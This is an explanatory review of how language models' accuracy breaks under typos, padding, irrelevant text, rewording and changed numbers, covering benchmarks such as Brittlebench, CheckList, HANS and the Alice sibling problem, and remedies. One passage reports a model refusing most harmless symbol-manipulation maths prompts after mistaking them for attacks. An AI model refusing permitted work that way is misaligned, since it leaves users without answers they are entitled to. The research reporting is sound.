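# The fragility of neural and neural-symbolic language systems, and what reliable deployment requires

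## Brittleness, distribution shift and reliability: the basic ideas

A neural language system processes text with a neural network, a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers a computer has tuned on data. Today the network is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit logical rules or with a second program that reasons by fixed steps. Either kind of system can score well on a test and then fail when a user phrases a question differently or asks about an unfamiliar place. Researchers call this tendency brittleness, and it is the main reason a high test score alone is weak evidence that a system can deal with customers unsupervised.

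### How the systems work

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. Training adjusts the network's numbers so that the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text get high probabilities. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers.

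With this procedure, the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Any change of wording, even one that a human reader would hardly notice, also changes the numbers going into the function and may change the output. Earlier neural systems mostly chose a label such as "positive" or marked a phrase in a paragraph, rather than writing free text. They did not have this randomness, but they were just as exposed to changes of wording.

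Two designs of neural-symbolic system matter most here. One introduces the rules during training. *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures* (Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that writes the rules into the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, so that breaking a rule increases the loss, just as a wrong answer does. The usual teaching example is the addition of handwritten digits. The training data label each pair of images only with its sum, and the rule of addition lets the network use errors in the sum to correct how it reads each digit.

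In the other design, a second program computes from or checks what the network writes. An LLM translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal language (autoformalization), then a solver works out what follows from the formal statements, or a proof checker verifies an argument line by line. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the mathematics system AlphaProof and LLM agents that work with checkers for the proof language Lean.

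A penalty during training encourages a network to respect a rule, but as Marra and colleagues point out, it permits trade-offs and guarantees nothing about future inputs. A checker that runs whenever the system is in use can reject an output that breaks the rule. Even then, the guarantee covers only the formal statement, and someone has to make sure that the network uses each symbol with its intended meaning, a property called semantic alignment. Without it, a system can take a reasoning shortcut, satisfying its rules while giving the symbols unintended meanings. For example, if the training data for the addition task leave out the sums and require only that the first two digits add up to the third, a network can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0.

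### What the terms mean

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a system and the inputs it receives in use. For example, if developers tested an assistant on questions from business travellers in March, the distribution shifts when families start booking for August. A perturbation is a smaller and more deliberate change to a single input that should leave the correct answer the same, such as substituting a synonym or a different first name. A system is brittle if perturbations or modest distribution shift tend to change whether its answers are correct, and robustness is the opposite of brittleness.

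Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, turned this into a number. They take N test items, edit each one slightly, and record whether the system is correct on the original (oᵢ = 1 if so, 0 if not) and on the edited version (mᵢ). The score is

U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

or, in words, the percentage of items on which correctness flipped. A flip from wrong to right counts against the system just as a flip from right to wrong does. That may look harsh, but a system that gets a question right only after somebody rewords it still depends on the wording. Because U compares correctness rather than answers, it also works for edits that change the right answer, such as adding "not".

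Reliability, the broadest of these terms, is how dependably a system does its task in its conditions of use. It includes robustness, consistency from one run to the next, failures that people can predict, and limits on the harm a failure does, but accuracy on a single test measures almost none of these.

Two hypothetical airline assistants each answer a test of 100 passenger questions, ten of them about travelling with pets. Both are 90% accurate. Assistant A gets every pet question wrong and every other question right, no matter how the passenger words it or how often the airline repeats the test. Assistant B has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the topic, and each attempt is independent of the others.

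| | Assistant A | Assistant B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct after someone rewords every question | 90 | 90 |
| Questions on which correctness flips after rewording (U) | 0 | 18 |
| Correct on all five of five runs | 90 | 59 |
| Correct when pet questions rise from 10 to 30 in 100 | 70 | 90 |

The 18 is the chance that exactly one of two independent attempts succeeds (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the 59 is 0.9 to the fifth power. Rewording doesn't change B's overall accuracy, so an airline that compared only the two totals would see no brittleness.

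Although A is robust to rewording, it is brittle under a shift in what passengers ask about, so any claim of robustness needs to specify the kind of change. A's great advantage is that its failures are predictable. The airline can have it decline pet questions and pass them to staff (abstention), after which it gives no wrong answers on this test. No such filter exists for B, because its errors are scattered. Harm has to be assessed separately, since one of B's errors might send a passenger to the wrong web page and another might promise a refund that the airline does not owe.

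Some developers now publish consistency figures. On a spreadsheet analysis test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### How researchers found brittleness behind high scores

The standard way to test a trained model is to hold back part of the data and measure accuracy on it. That part comes from the same source as the training data, so any pattern that happens to work in one tends to work in the other. Between 2017 and 2020, three groups built tests to expose this weakness. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, and the scores are now only of historical interest.

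*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested models on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, after adding to each paragraph one sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. To create the sentence, Jia and Liang changed the question's names and key words, invented an answer of the right type, combined the two into a statement and had crowdworkers correct the grammar. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A leading model correctly answered John Elway, who was named in the paragraph, but changed its answer to Jeff Dean when the paragraph was extended with a sentence about a quarterback of that name who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

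Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and 100 is a perfect match. Part of the fall came from the method, which tried up to five added sentences per paragraph and kept whichever lowered the model's score most. Adding a single sentence picked at random still lowered the average to about 47, while human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. The models were apparently matching words between question and paragraph, which seldom led to wrong answers on standard test questions.

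Two years later McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, named the shortcuts in advance and then tested for them. The task was inference: given one sentence, decide whether a second must be true. They suspected that models said yes in any of these cases:

- All the words of the second sentence occur in the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then imply "The doctor paid the actor".
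- The second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, as "The actor danced" is of "The doctor near the actor danced".
- The second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, as "The artist slept" is of "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Training encouraged such habits, because in MNLI, the training set for all four models, 2,158 examples supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. The group generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which the shortcuts get wrong. On that half, where guessing would score 50%, the models mostly scored below 10%. BERT, then among the best models available, scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

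HANS consists of sentences chosen because the shortcuts fail on them, so its scores help to diagnose why a model fails but do not estimate how often it would fail on ordinary text. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe, which suggests that much of the fault lay in the original training data, where the shortcuts had worked.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested commercial products in *Beyond Accuracy*, which neither of the earlier studies did. Their method, CheckList, borrows the idea of testing one capability at a time from software engineering. It uses three kinds of test: very simple cases that any competent system should pass, changes to the input that should not affect the output, and edits that should shift the output in a known direction. Among other systems, they tested the paid services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer for judging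 whether a text is positive or negative. Much of the test material was messages about airlines. Swapping one place name for another changed Google's result in 20.8% of cases. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed every time and Google's failed 90.4% of the time.

The gap between the two kinds of testing is clearest for the research model RoBERTa, which had 94.8% accuracy on its standard test but failed 54.8% of questions followed by "No", such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." In a separate trial, the team behind a commercial sentiment product used CheckList on its own model and found new bugs, even though the team had already tested the model extensively and customers were using it.

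Larger models removed many of these faults but remained brittle in other ways. Otmakhova and colleagues tested LLMs including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, both leading models of 2025, and found that they were more robust than older networks but still failed on many edited inputs. Natural rewording hurt performance more than flipped letters did, and on some tests reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning models.

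### Three meanings of "experimental"

Whether progress on these systems is still experimental depends on what "experimental" means. It can mean that researchers have shown a system to work only on research benchmarks, that people use it without evidence to put an upper limit on how often it fails, or that people use it only with a person checking the output. A system can be experimental in some of these senses and not others. For example, when a programmer reads every line an LLM writes, the LLM is experimental in the second and third senses, because its failure rate is unknown and a person checks its output, but not in the first, because it is in daily commercial use.

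The benchmark-only sense is plainly wrong for neural models, which are in mass use. Companies were selling access to them before CheckList existed, and Anthropic now offers its Claude Fable 5.2 model to individual subscribers and through the large cloud platforms, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The claim that no one has bounded the failure rate is much harder to dismiss. A vendor's benchmark table gives success rates on the benchmarks' tasks, but an airline cannot tell from it how often the model will misstate the airline's baggage rules.

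Neural-symbolic systems differ in how far they have moved beyond benchmarks. Marra and colleagues regard symbolic tools as already central to the leading models, both in use and in training. Bougzime and colleagues, however, write that the expected benefits in engineering design "remain hypotheses" until industrial-scale testing has been done. Both views can be right because they concern different designs and different jobs.

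### Ability and dependability in late 2026

AI models now solve famous open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped solve long-standing open problems and scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Before their release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (the same model with fewer safeguards) solved two open problems in black hole physics, as Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

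Models do less well on paid everyday work. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests them on 240 real freelance projects, from floor plans to data analysis, which took professionals 28.9 hours on average. A model's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best score was 2.5% at the launch in October 2025 and 15.8% by July 2026. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in Anthropic's table, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. No higher public result had appeared by early December. Scores have risen very fast, but the best model still falls short of the professional standard on nearly three in five projects.

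That figure reflects skill as well as reliability. Many of the projects call for 3D models, audio or video, and a model may fail one because it lacks the skill rather than because it uses the skill erratically. The 41.3% is therefore not a forecast for an assistant that answers questions about luggage. Results on office work are similar, however. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including those two, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

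The Center for AI Safety found in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that the models' success did not decline on longer projects, so how long a project takes a person does not predict whether a model will succeed. Bad results can also look good. When asked for a floor plan and a picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have been based on was crude and malformed. When the Center had an AI agent grade the projects, the agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges had accepted 6.25%.

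## Typos, stray characters and irrelevant text

Customers misspell words, paste in text with stray quotation marks, and forward long email chains with one question at the end. None of this changes the right answer, but it changes some of the answers models give. How many depends heavily on which edits researchers try and how they measure the effect, so the headline figures need careful interpretation.

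*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is one of the broadest recent tests. It edits the questions in eight existing benchmarks in ways that should not change the correct answers, and compares models' scores before and after.

### How Brittlebench edits a question

Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA), ranging from school science to graduate-level physics. In the other two, a model writes a short program (HumanEval) or solves a school arithmetic problem (GSM8K). The team ran GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models of late 2025, and six open-weight Llama and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

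The edits fall into four groups:

- Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, delete small words such as "of" and "to", split words in two or run them together.
- Padding puts five spaces, five quotation marks or five line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- Paraphrasing has another model, GPT-4o, reword the question.

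If an edit makes a question unanswerable, a wrong answer is not evidence that the model is fragile, so the team checked the four kinds of edit most likely to do this. An LLM judge examined 2,400 edited questions and found five in which the edit had destroyed something needed for the answer, for instance by breaking up the phrase "greater than". Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and the judge agreed with them 94% of the time.

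Answerable questions can still be unrealistic. By default, Brittlebench gives every word a 50% chance of a typo. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026), a similar test of small models, includes an example that begins "Which ov thr following fallacies happens which slmeone concludes that zomeone", and only about three in ten words of that question are wrong. Few passengers type even that badly, so Brittlebench's typo results apply to garbled messages rather than ordinary careless typing.

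### What the edits cost

The table gives accuracy on the unedited multiple-choice questions, then the percentage points each model lost to each group of edits.

| Model | Unedited accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
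| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each loss is the one caused by the most damaging edit in the group, not the group's average. Claude's 6.5-point loss came from extra spaces. It lost 4.6 points to deleted small words, 4.3 to typos and 1.9 or less to each of the other three word-level edits, for a mean of 3.2 across all six. GPT-5's worst word-level loss was 9.3 points, and its mean was 5.5. In the padding column, Claude's 1.9-point loss came from quotation marks, while padding with spaces or line breaks slightly raised its score. A group of six edits is also more likely to include a very damaging one than a group of three, so the word-level column looks somewhat worse next to the others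 than it should.

The worst-case result is useful if one kind of damage might be common, for example because a web form inserts stray spaces into every message. The mean is a better guide when the kind of damage varies from message to message.

Romanou and colleagues write that performance fell by "up to ~21%", which also matches a single cell of the table. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model tested, fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt had quotation marks at both ends, a drop of 21.6 percentage points, or about half of its correct answers. The lower score is worse than guessing among four options, so part of the fall may reflect answers that the scoring program could not extract rather than wrong choices. Neither of the two leading models lost nearly as much from any single edit.

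Some results outside the table are worse. When the prompt also contained a few solved examples, quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 76.7% to 49.4%. In a separate trial on MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered the same model's score by up to 45 points, and the order of the two edits affected the size of the drop.

On the programming test, word-level edits lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the prompt's broken spacing into their code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number". The logic was often sound, but the stray spaces inside names stopped the programs from running. Such copying would leave ordinary prose readable but would corrupt a booking reference. On the arithmetic problems, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 45 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by fewer than five, so results for one model do not reliably predict results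 for another.

A single edit changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting those where only two neighbours swapped places. GPT-5 and Claude were not part of this calculation. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, was 0.91 when the edit only put spaces around punctuation. For quotation marks and line breaks it fell to between 0.63 and 0.67, which means substantial reshuffling. A lead of a point or two on a public benchmark is therefore a weak reason for an airline to prefer one open-weight model to another.

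### How a typo changes what the model receives

An LLM receives tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The network then looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers, and starts all its computation from these embeddings.

Developers build the vocabulary from the character sequences that are most frequent in a large body of text, so a common word such as "dividend" may have its own entry. The misspelling "diividend", from another of Kodavali and Singh's examples, almost certainly has none, so the tokenizer has to assemble it from fragments, perhaps "di", "ivid" and "end". One extra letter thus replaces a familiar embedding with three unrelated ones, and the network has to work out the word from these and their surroundings. It usually succeeds, because its training text contains many misspellings, but success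 depends on the context and on how often similar fragments occurred in training. Extra spaces inside a word have much the same effect.

Romanou and colleagues used a separate embedding model to measure how much their edits changed the meaning of a whole question. The average similarity between original and edited versions was 0.962, where 1 means identical. Most of the meaning is therefore preserved, and the errors come from the little that is lost or from how the network uses what remains. Tokenization explains how a tiny edit can matter, but not why five quotation marks do more harm than five spaces.

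The strangest failures of this kind are now mainly of historical interest. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that versions of GPT-3 could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, and produced unrelated words instead. The username had its own entry in the vocabulary but had hardly ever occurred in the training text, so training had barely adjusted its embedding. People called such entries glitch tokens. Ordinary typos work differently, because they break a word into pieces that occurred many times in the training text, but in other combinations.

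### Hard questions and unstable ones

A model can get a question wrong because the question is too hard for it or because of the question's particular wording. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error. Romanou and colleagues separate them by asking each question in many wordings and calculating how much of the variance in the results comes from each cause.

Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let pᵢ be the share of wordings in which the model answers question i correctly. Then

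Var(Y) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second, the prompt part, is zero for any question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and largest for a question it gets right with half of the wordings. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers four questions correctly in 100%, 100%, 50% and 0% of wordings.

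- Its average accuracy is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234.
- The prompt part is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.0625.
- Brittleness is 0.0625 / 0.234, or about 27%.

The score was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude. These scores don't measure the share of answers that change. In the example, the score is 27%, but two wordings chosen at random would disagree on 12.5% of questions.

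The score also depends on how many hard questions are left. If the model learned to answer the fourth question every time, total variance would fall to 0.109 and brittleness would rise to 57%, though the model would still handle wording exactly as before. Something like this probably happened on MMLU and GPQA, where the prompt part made up more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar levels on those tests, leaving sensitivity to wording as the main difference between them.

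A more serious weakness is that the team ran each wording only once. Suppose the airline's Assistant B from the previous section, which has a 90% chance of getting any question right regardless of wording, were asked the same question in 20 wordings. It would fail on about two of them by chance. The formula would attribute nearly all of the variance in its results to the prompt and give it a brittleness score near 100%, even though wording has no effect on it. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their prompt figures an upper bound. They ran Claude with its randomness setting at zero, which should keep the error small for that model. To separate the effect of wording from chance, a tester has to run each version of a question several times.

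### Steady averages, changed answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words (random strings of three to eight letters) in front of questions from four benchmarks. They gave each model every question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts twice each. The invented words contain no information about the question, so a dependable model should answer as if they were not there.

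Most models' average accuracy changed little. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of the benchmarks, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1. But performance on individual questions changed considerably, with some becoming harder for the model and others easier.

Suppose an assistant answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Adding irrelevant text before the questions makes 30 of those right answers wrong and 30 of the wrong answers right.

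| | Right with the text | Wrong with the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Wrong without it | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but 60 results have changed. Thirty passengers who would have received correct answers now receive wrong ones, and 30 others now receive correct answers instead of wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues use two measures in which gains and losses do not cancel. If Δᵢ is the change in the model's success rate on question i, instability is the average of |Δᵢ|, the size of the change regardless of direction. In the example, it is 60 / 1,000, or 6%. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop in success rate among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. In the example, 30 of these 100 questions go from always right to always wrong and 70 do not change, so worst-tail degradation is 30%.

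Chance inflates both measures. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 attempts will typically differ by about 13 percentage points even when nothing has changed. The team therefore estimated this inflation by computing both measures on two sets drawn from the runs without the text, then subtracted it.

After this correction, GPT-5.5's instability ranged from 1.4% to 4.9% across benchmarks, and its worst-tail degradation from 4.3% to 12.2%. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation reached 26.2%. Mistral Large 3 did worst, losing 53.2 points on the most affected tenth of GPQA. Some average scores also changed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA when gibberish preceded the questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points on a test of short factual questions.

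GPT-5.4 was unstable after random web pages as well as after gibberish. On both benchmarks used for this comparison, it was most unstable after a conversation history of 20 unrelated questions and answers, which closely resembles a long airline chat in which a passenger moves from seat selection to refunds. Airline customers would not send 10,000 tokens of gibberish, but even ten tokens of invented words had a measurable effect.

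It is hard to predict which questions added text will harm. The changes in one model did not correlate with those in another, so an airline that compiled a list of fragile questions would have to start again after switching models. A model's own uncertainty helps a little with prediction. When text is added, results tend to change more on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong without it. The correlation is modest, at 0.21, and cannot be used to predict whether results will improve or worsen.

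The kind of mistake varied with the task. An LLM annotator attributed 62% of GPT-5.4's new errors on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to faulty calculation. On the factual questions, almost all the new errors were invented facts. Either kind of error would matter in an answer about excess-baggage fees.

More capable models were not reliably more stable. Training Google's Gemma 4 12B to be an assistant raised its MMLU score from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5% to 40.7%. The same kind of training also made Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B less stable.

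### Longer reasoning and newer models

Most of these figures come from models that had little or no opportunity to reason before answering. Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, and Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. This evidently handicapped GPT-5, which scored lower on unedited questions than Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Its Brittlebench results therefore don't show whether GPT-5 as most people use it is more brittle than Claude. The comparison is also inconclusive because the word-level loss ranges from 4 to 10 points for Claude and from 4 to 17 for GPT-5, depending on how the six benchmarks are mixed.

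More reasoning reduces the effect of irrelevant text. When Zhang and colleagues had the older GPT-4.1 work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. The improvement was smaller on factual questions, presumably because reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. A low reasoning setting brought GPT-5.4 most of the way to GPT-5.5's level. Raising the setting from medium to high brought no further improvement on the worst-hit questions for either model.

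The evidence is mixed on whether step-by-step reasoning helps with damaged wording. Romanou and colleagues report that it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos, deleted words and extra spaces only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. (These figures pool all the questions from which the program could extract an answer, so they are not comparable with the table above.) *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite effect. With keyboard typos in the prompt, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points in thinking mode, the largest drop of any leading model in that study, although its accuracy on clean prompts was almost the same as in standard mode. The samples were small (n = 100), so an accuracy near 75% measured on one of them is uncertain by about eight points either way.

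The way a model reasons could explain both sets of results. When a clear question follows a page of gibberish, the model can restate the question and ignore the rest. But if the question itself is garbled, the model may misread it and base its reasoning on that mistake. Romanou and colleagues found some support for this. Edits slightly lowered the quality of Claude's written reasoning, as graded by another model, and poorer reasoning was associated with more wrong answers.

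Newer models also differ sharply in how well they handle harsher edits. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, a study from April 2026, applied 13 text transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Average accuracy fell 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, largely because Claude refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The study attributes these refusals to safety training that had led the model to mistake odd-looking text for an attack. In customer service, a needless refusal does less harm than a confident wrong answer, but both lower an accuracy score equally.

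The most recent model in any of these studies is GPT-5.5, which is older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The trend from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is encouraging, but it covers only two models from one company. None of these studies establishes an upper limit on how often untidy input will produce a wrong answer in a real service, and in that sense such models are still experimental.

### Remedies

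An obvious remedy is to put the same question to the model in several formats and average the results. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested this and several other methods on eight open-weight models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. The formats differed in features such as capitalization, separators and whether the options were labelled with letters or numerals. The researchers measured the gap between each model's accuracy in its best and worst formats over 52 tasks.

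Averaging significantly reduced the spread on four of the eight models, but it lowered accuracy and multiplied the computation needed by the number of formats. Accuracy fell because a single bad format can outweigh the others. For example, if the correct answer gets probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 in three formats, the average is 0.47. With only two options, the model then picks the wrong one, even though two of the three formats favour the correct answer.

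A method called batch calibration did better, reducing the spread on six models and raising accuracy on all eight with almost no extra computation. It uses a batch of questions to estimate the model's bias towards each possible answer, then subtracts that bias. The method works only when the model chooses from a fixed list, and it assumes that the correct answers are fairly evenly distributed. When the team made one answer correct 90% of the time, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's. An airline sorting messages into "baggage", "refund" and a dozen rarer categories would be closer to that case than to an even distribution.

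In the same comparison, training on varied formats reduced the spread on only one of the eight models. A possible reason appears in later work by Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They found that different phrasings of a task pulled 57–64% of a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) in conflicting directions, so the pulls partly cancel when a batch of training examples mixes phrasings. Keeping to one phrasing per batch raised a small Llama model's score on the worst phrasing from 0.210 to 0.363, where 1 is perfect overlap with the reference answer. More elaborate methods that penalised differences between phrasings mostly did no better. A gap of 40–57% between the best and worst phrasings remained with every method, though the largest models in the study had only 8 billion parameters.

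Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, intervened inside the network instead. Let M(x) be one of the values that the network computes from a clean prompt x, and let δ be random damage such as typos. If the damage pushed M up as often and as far as it pushed it down, the average effect would be zero. In practice there is often a systematic shift,

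E[M(x + δ)] − M(x)

where E stands for the average over many random kinds of damage. The team created 200 damaged versions of each question, measured the shift in the scores from which the model picks its answer, and fitted a simple formula that predicts the shift from the input. The corrected model subtracts the prediction. Fitting the formula requires clean prompts but not their correct answers, and running it costs next to nothing. (The same theory yields guarantees for some inputs, a subject that belongs with the later discussion of failure rates.)

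On three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the correction recovered on average between 51% and 66% of the accuracy lost to typos, invisible characters and stray markup. For format changes, it recovered between 20% and 93%, and at the lower end the results varied so much from task to task that the average means little. The team had also selected tasks on which the damage lowered accuracy, which makes any remedy look more effective.

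The correction also makes the model worse on clean prompts. Typos and similar damage reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21%. The correction restored about two-thirds of that loss, or 14%, but reduced accuracy on undamaged prompts by 16%. By rough arithmetic, it improves overall accuracy only if more than half of all messages are damaged. Qwen3 8B lost only 1% on clean prompts, but damaged prompts had done little to reduce its accuracy in the first place. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an airline that rents a closed model could not apply it itself.

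Such an airline can still change the text it sends. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, compared 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and found that the stable ones tended to use technical terms and specify exactly what to do. "Validate function parameters" gave steadier results than "Check the inputs". They then built a program that rewrites vague requests this way, and it cut the variation in quality on programming tasks by 40.7% without lowering the average. Another LLM graded the answers, so the result is less solid than one based on tasks with known solutions. Rewriting also carries a risk for passengers' messages that it does not carry for programmers' requests. "My bag never came" could mean a delayed bag or a lost one, and a rewrite that picks one of them may send the passenger to the wrong rules.

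Testing whether any of these remedies works on free-text answers requires close reading. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that the answer to an edited prompt can closely resemble the original answer and still differ in a name, a number or the conclusion. For example, two replies about a cancelled flight might differ only in the size of the refund, and a program that scores only overall similarity would rate them as nearly the same.

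## Simple problems with changed numbers and names

Another way to test a model is to change the numbers or names in a clean question. Unlike adding typos or stray text, this may change the answer, but the method for finding it stays the same. Anyone who can work out the cost of three tickets at €80 each can do the same for four at €70. A model that solves only one version does not have a dependable method for such questions. Some researchers go further and conclude that language models do not reason at all.

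### The Alice problem

Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? He has Alice's M sisters plus Alice herself, so the answer is M + 1. The tempting mistake is to answer M, which leaves Alice out.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave dozens of models these four versions:

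| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

They posed each version of the problem at least 30 times with each of several instructions. Some instructions told the model to think carefully, and one allowed it to give only the answer.

Most models were right less than 40% of the time, and many never gave a correct answer. When allowed to write out their reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. GPT-4 was right almost every time on version 4 and wrong almost every time on version 3. If its chance of success had been 48% on every attempt, it would usually have given between 21 and 37 correct answers in 60 attempts at one version.

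To find out whether the models lacked some basic skill, the team asked other questions about the same family: how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Even models that had nearly always failed the original question did well on these, and the swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the best control, since its answer is also M + 1 and its versions use the same numbers. The question about the sister's brothers is weaker evidence, because a model can answer it by copying the number next to "brothers".

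The four versions differ in the order of the siblings as well as their numbers. Versions 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, while versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first. Order alone does not explain the swings in performance. In a trial from an earlier version of the paper, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), the problem stated that Alice is female. GPT-4o then did very well on versions 2 and 4, which have one or two sisters, and badly on versions 1 and 3, which have four or six. Each of those pairs includes both orders. The added statement also raised the models' average scores, although the word "she" already conveyed the same information.

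Reasoning models, trained to write out their working at length before answering, did much better but were still unstable. The original problem had been public since May 2024 and might have entered the models' training data, so the team used three related problems, about friends, cousins and two circles of colleagues. Average accuracy on these was below 20% for the largest conventional models, 30–60% for most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, and above 70% for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini. Yet on the colleagues problem, o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time when Alice had one female colleague and less than 10% when she had six.

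High scores on hard mathematics did not guarantee success on the friends problem, which has the same structure as the original:

| Model | AIME 2024 competition problems (%) | Friends problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 0.3 |

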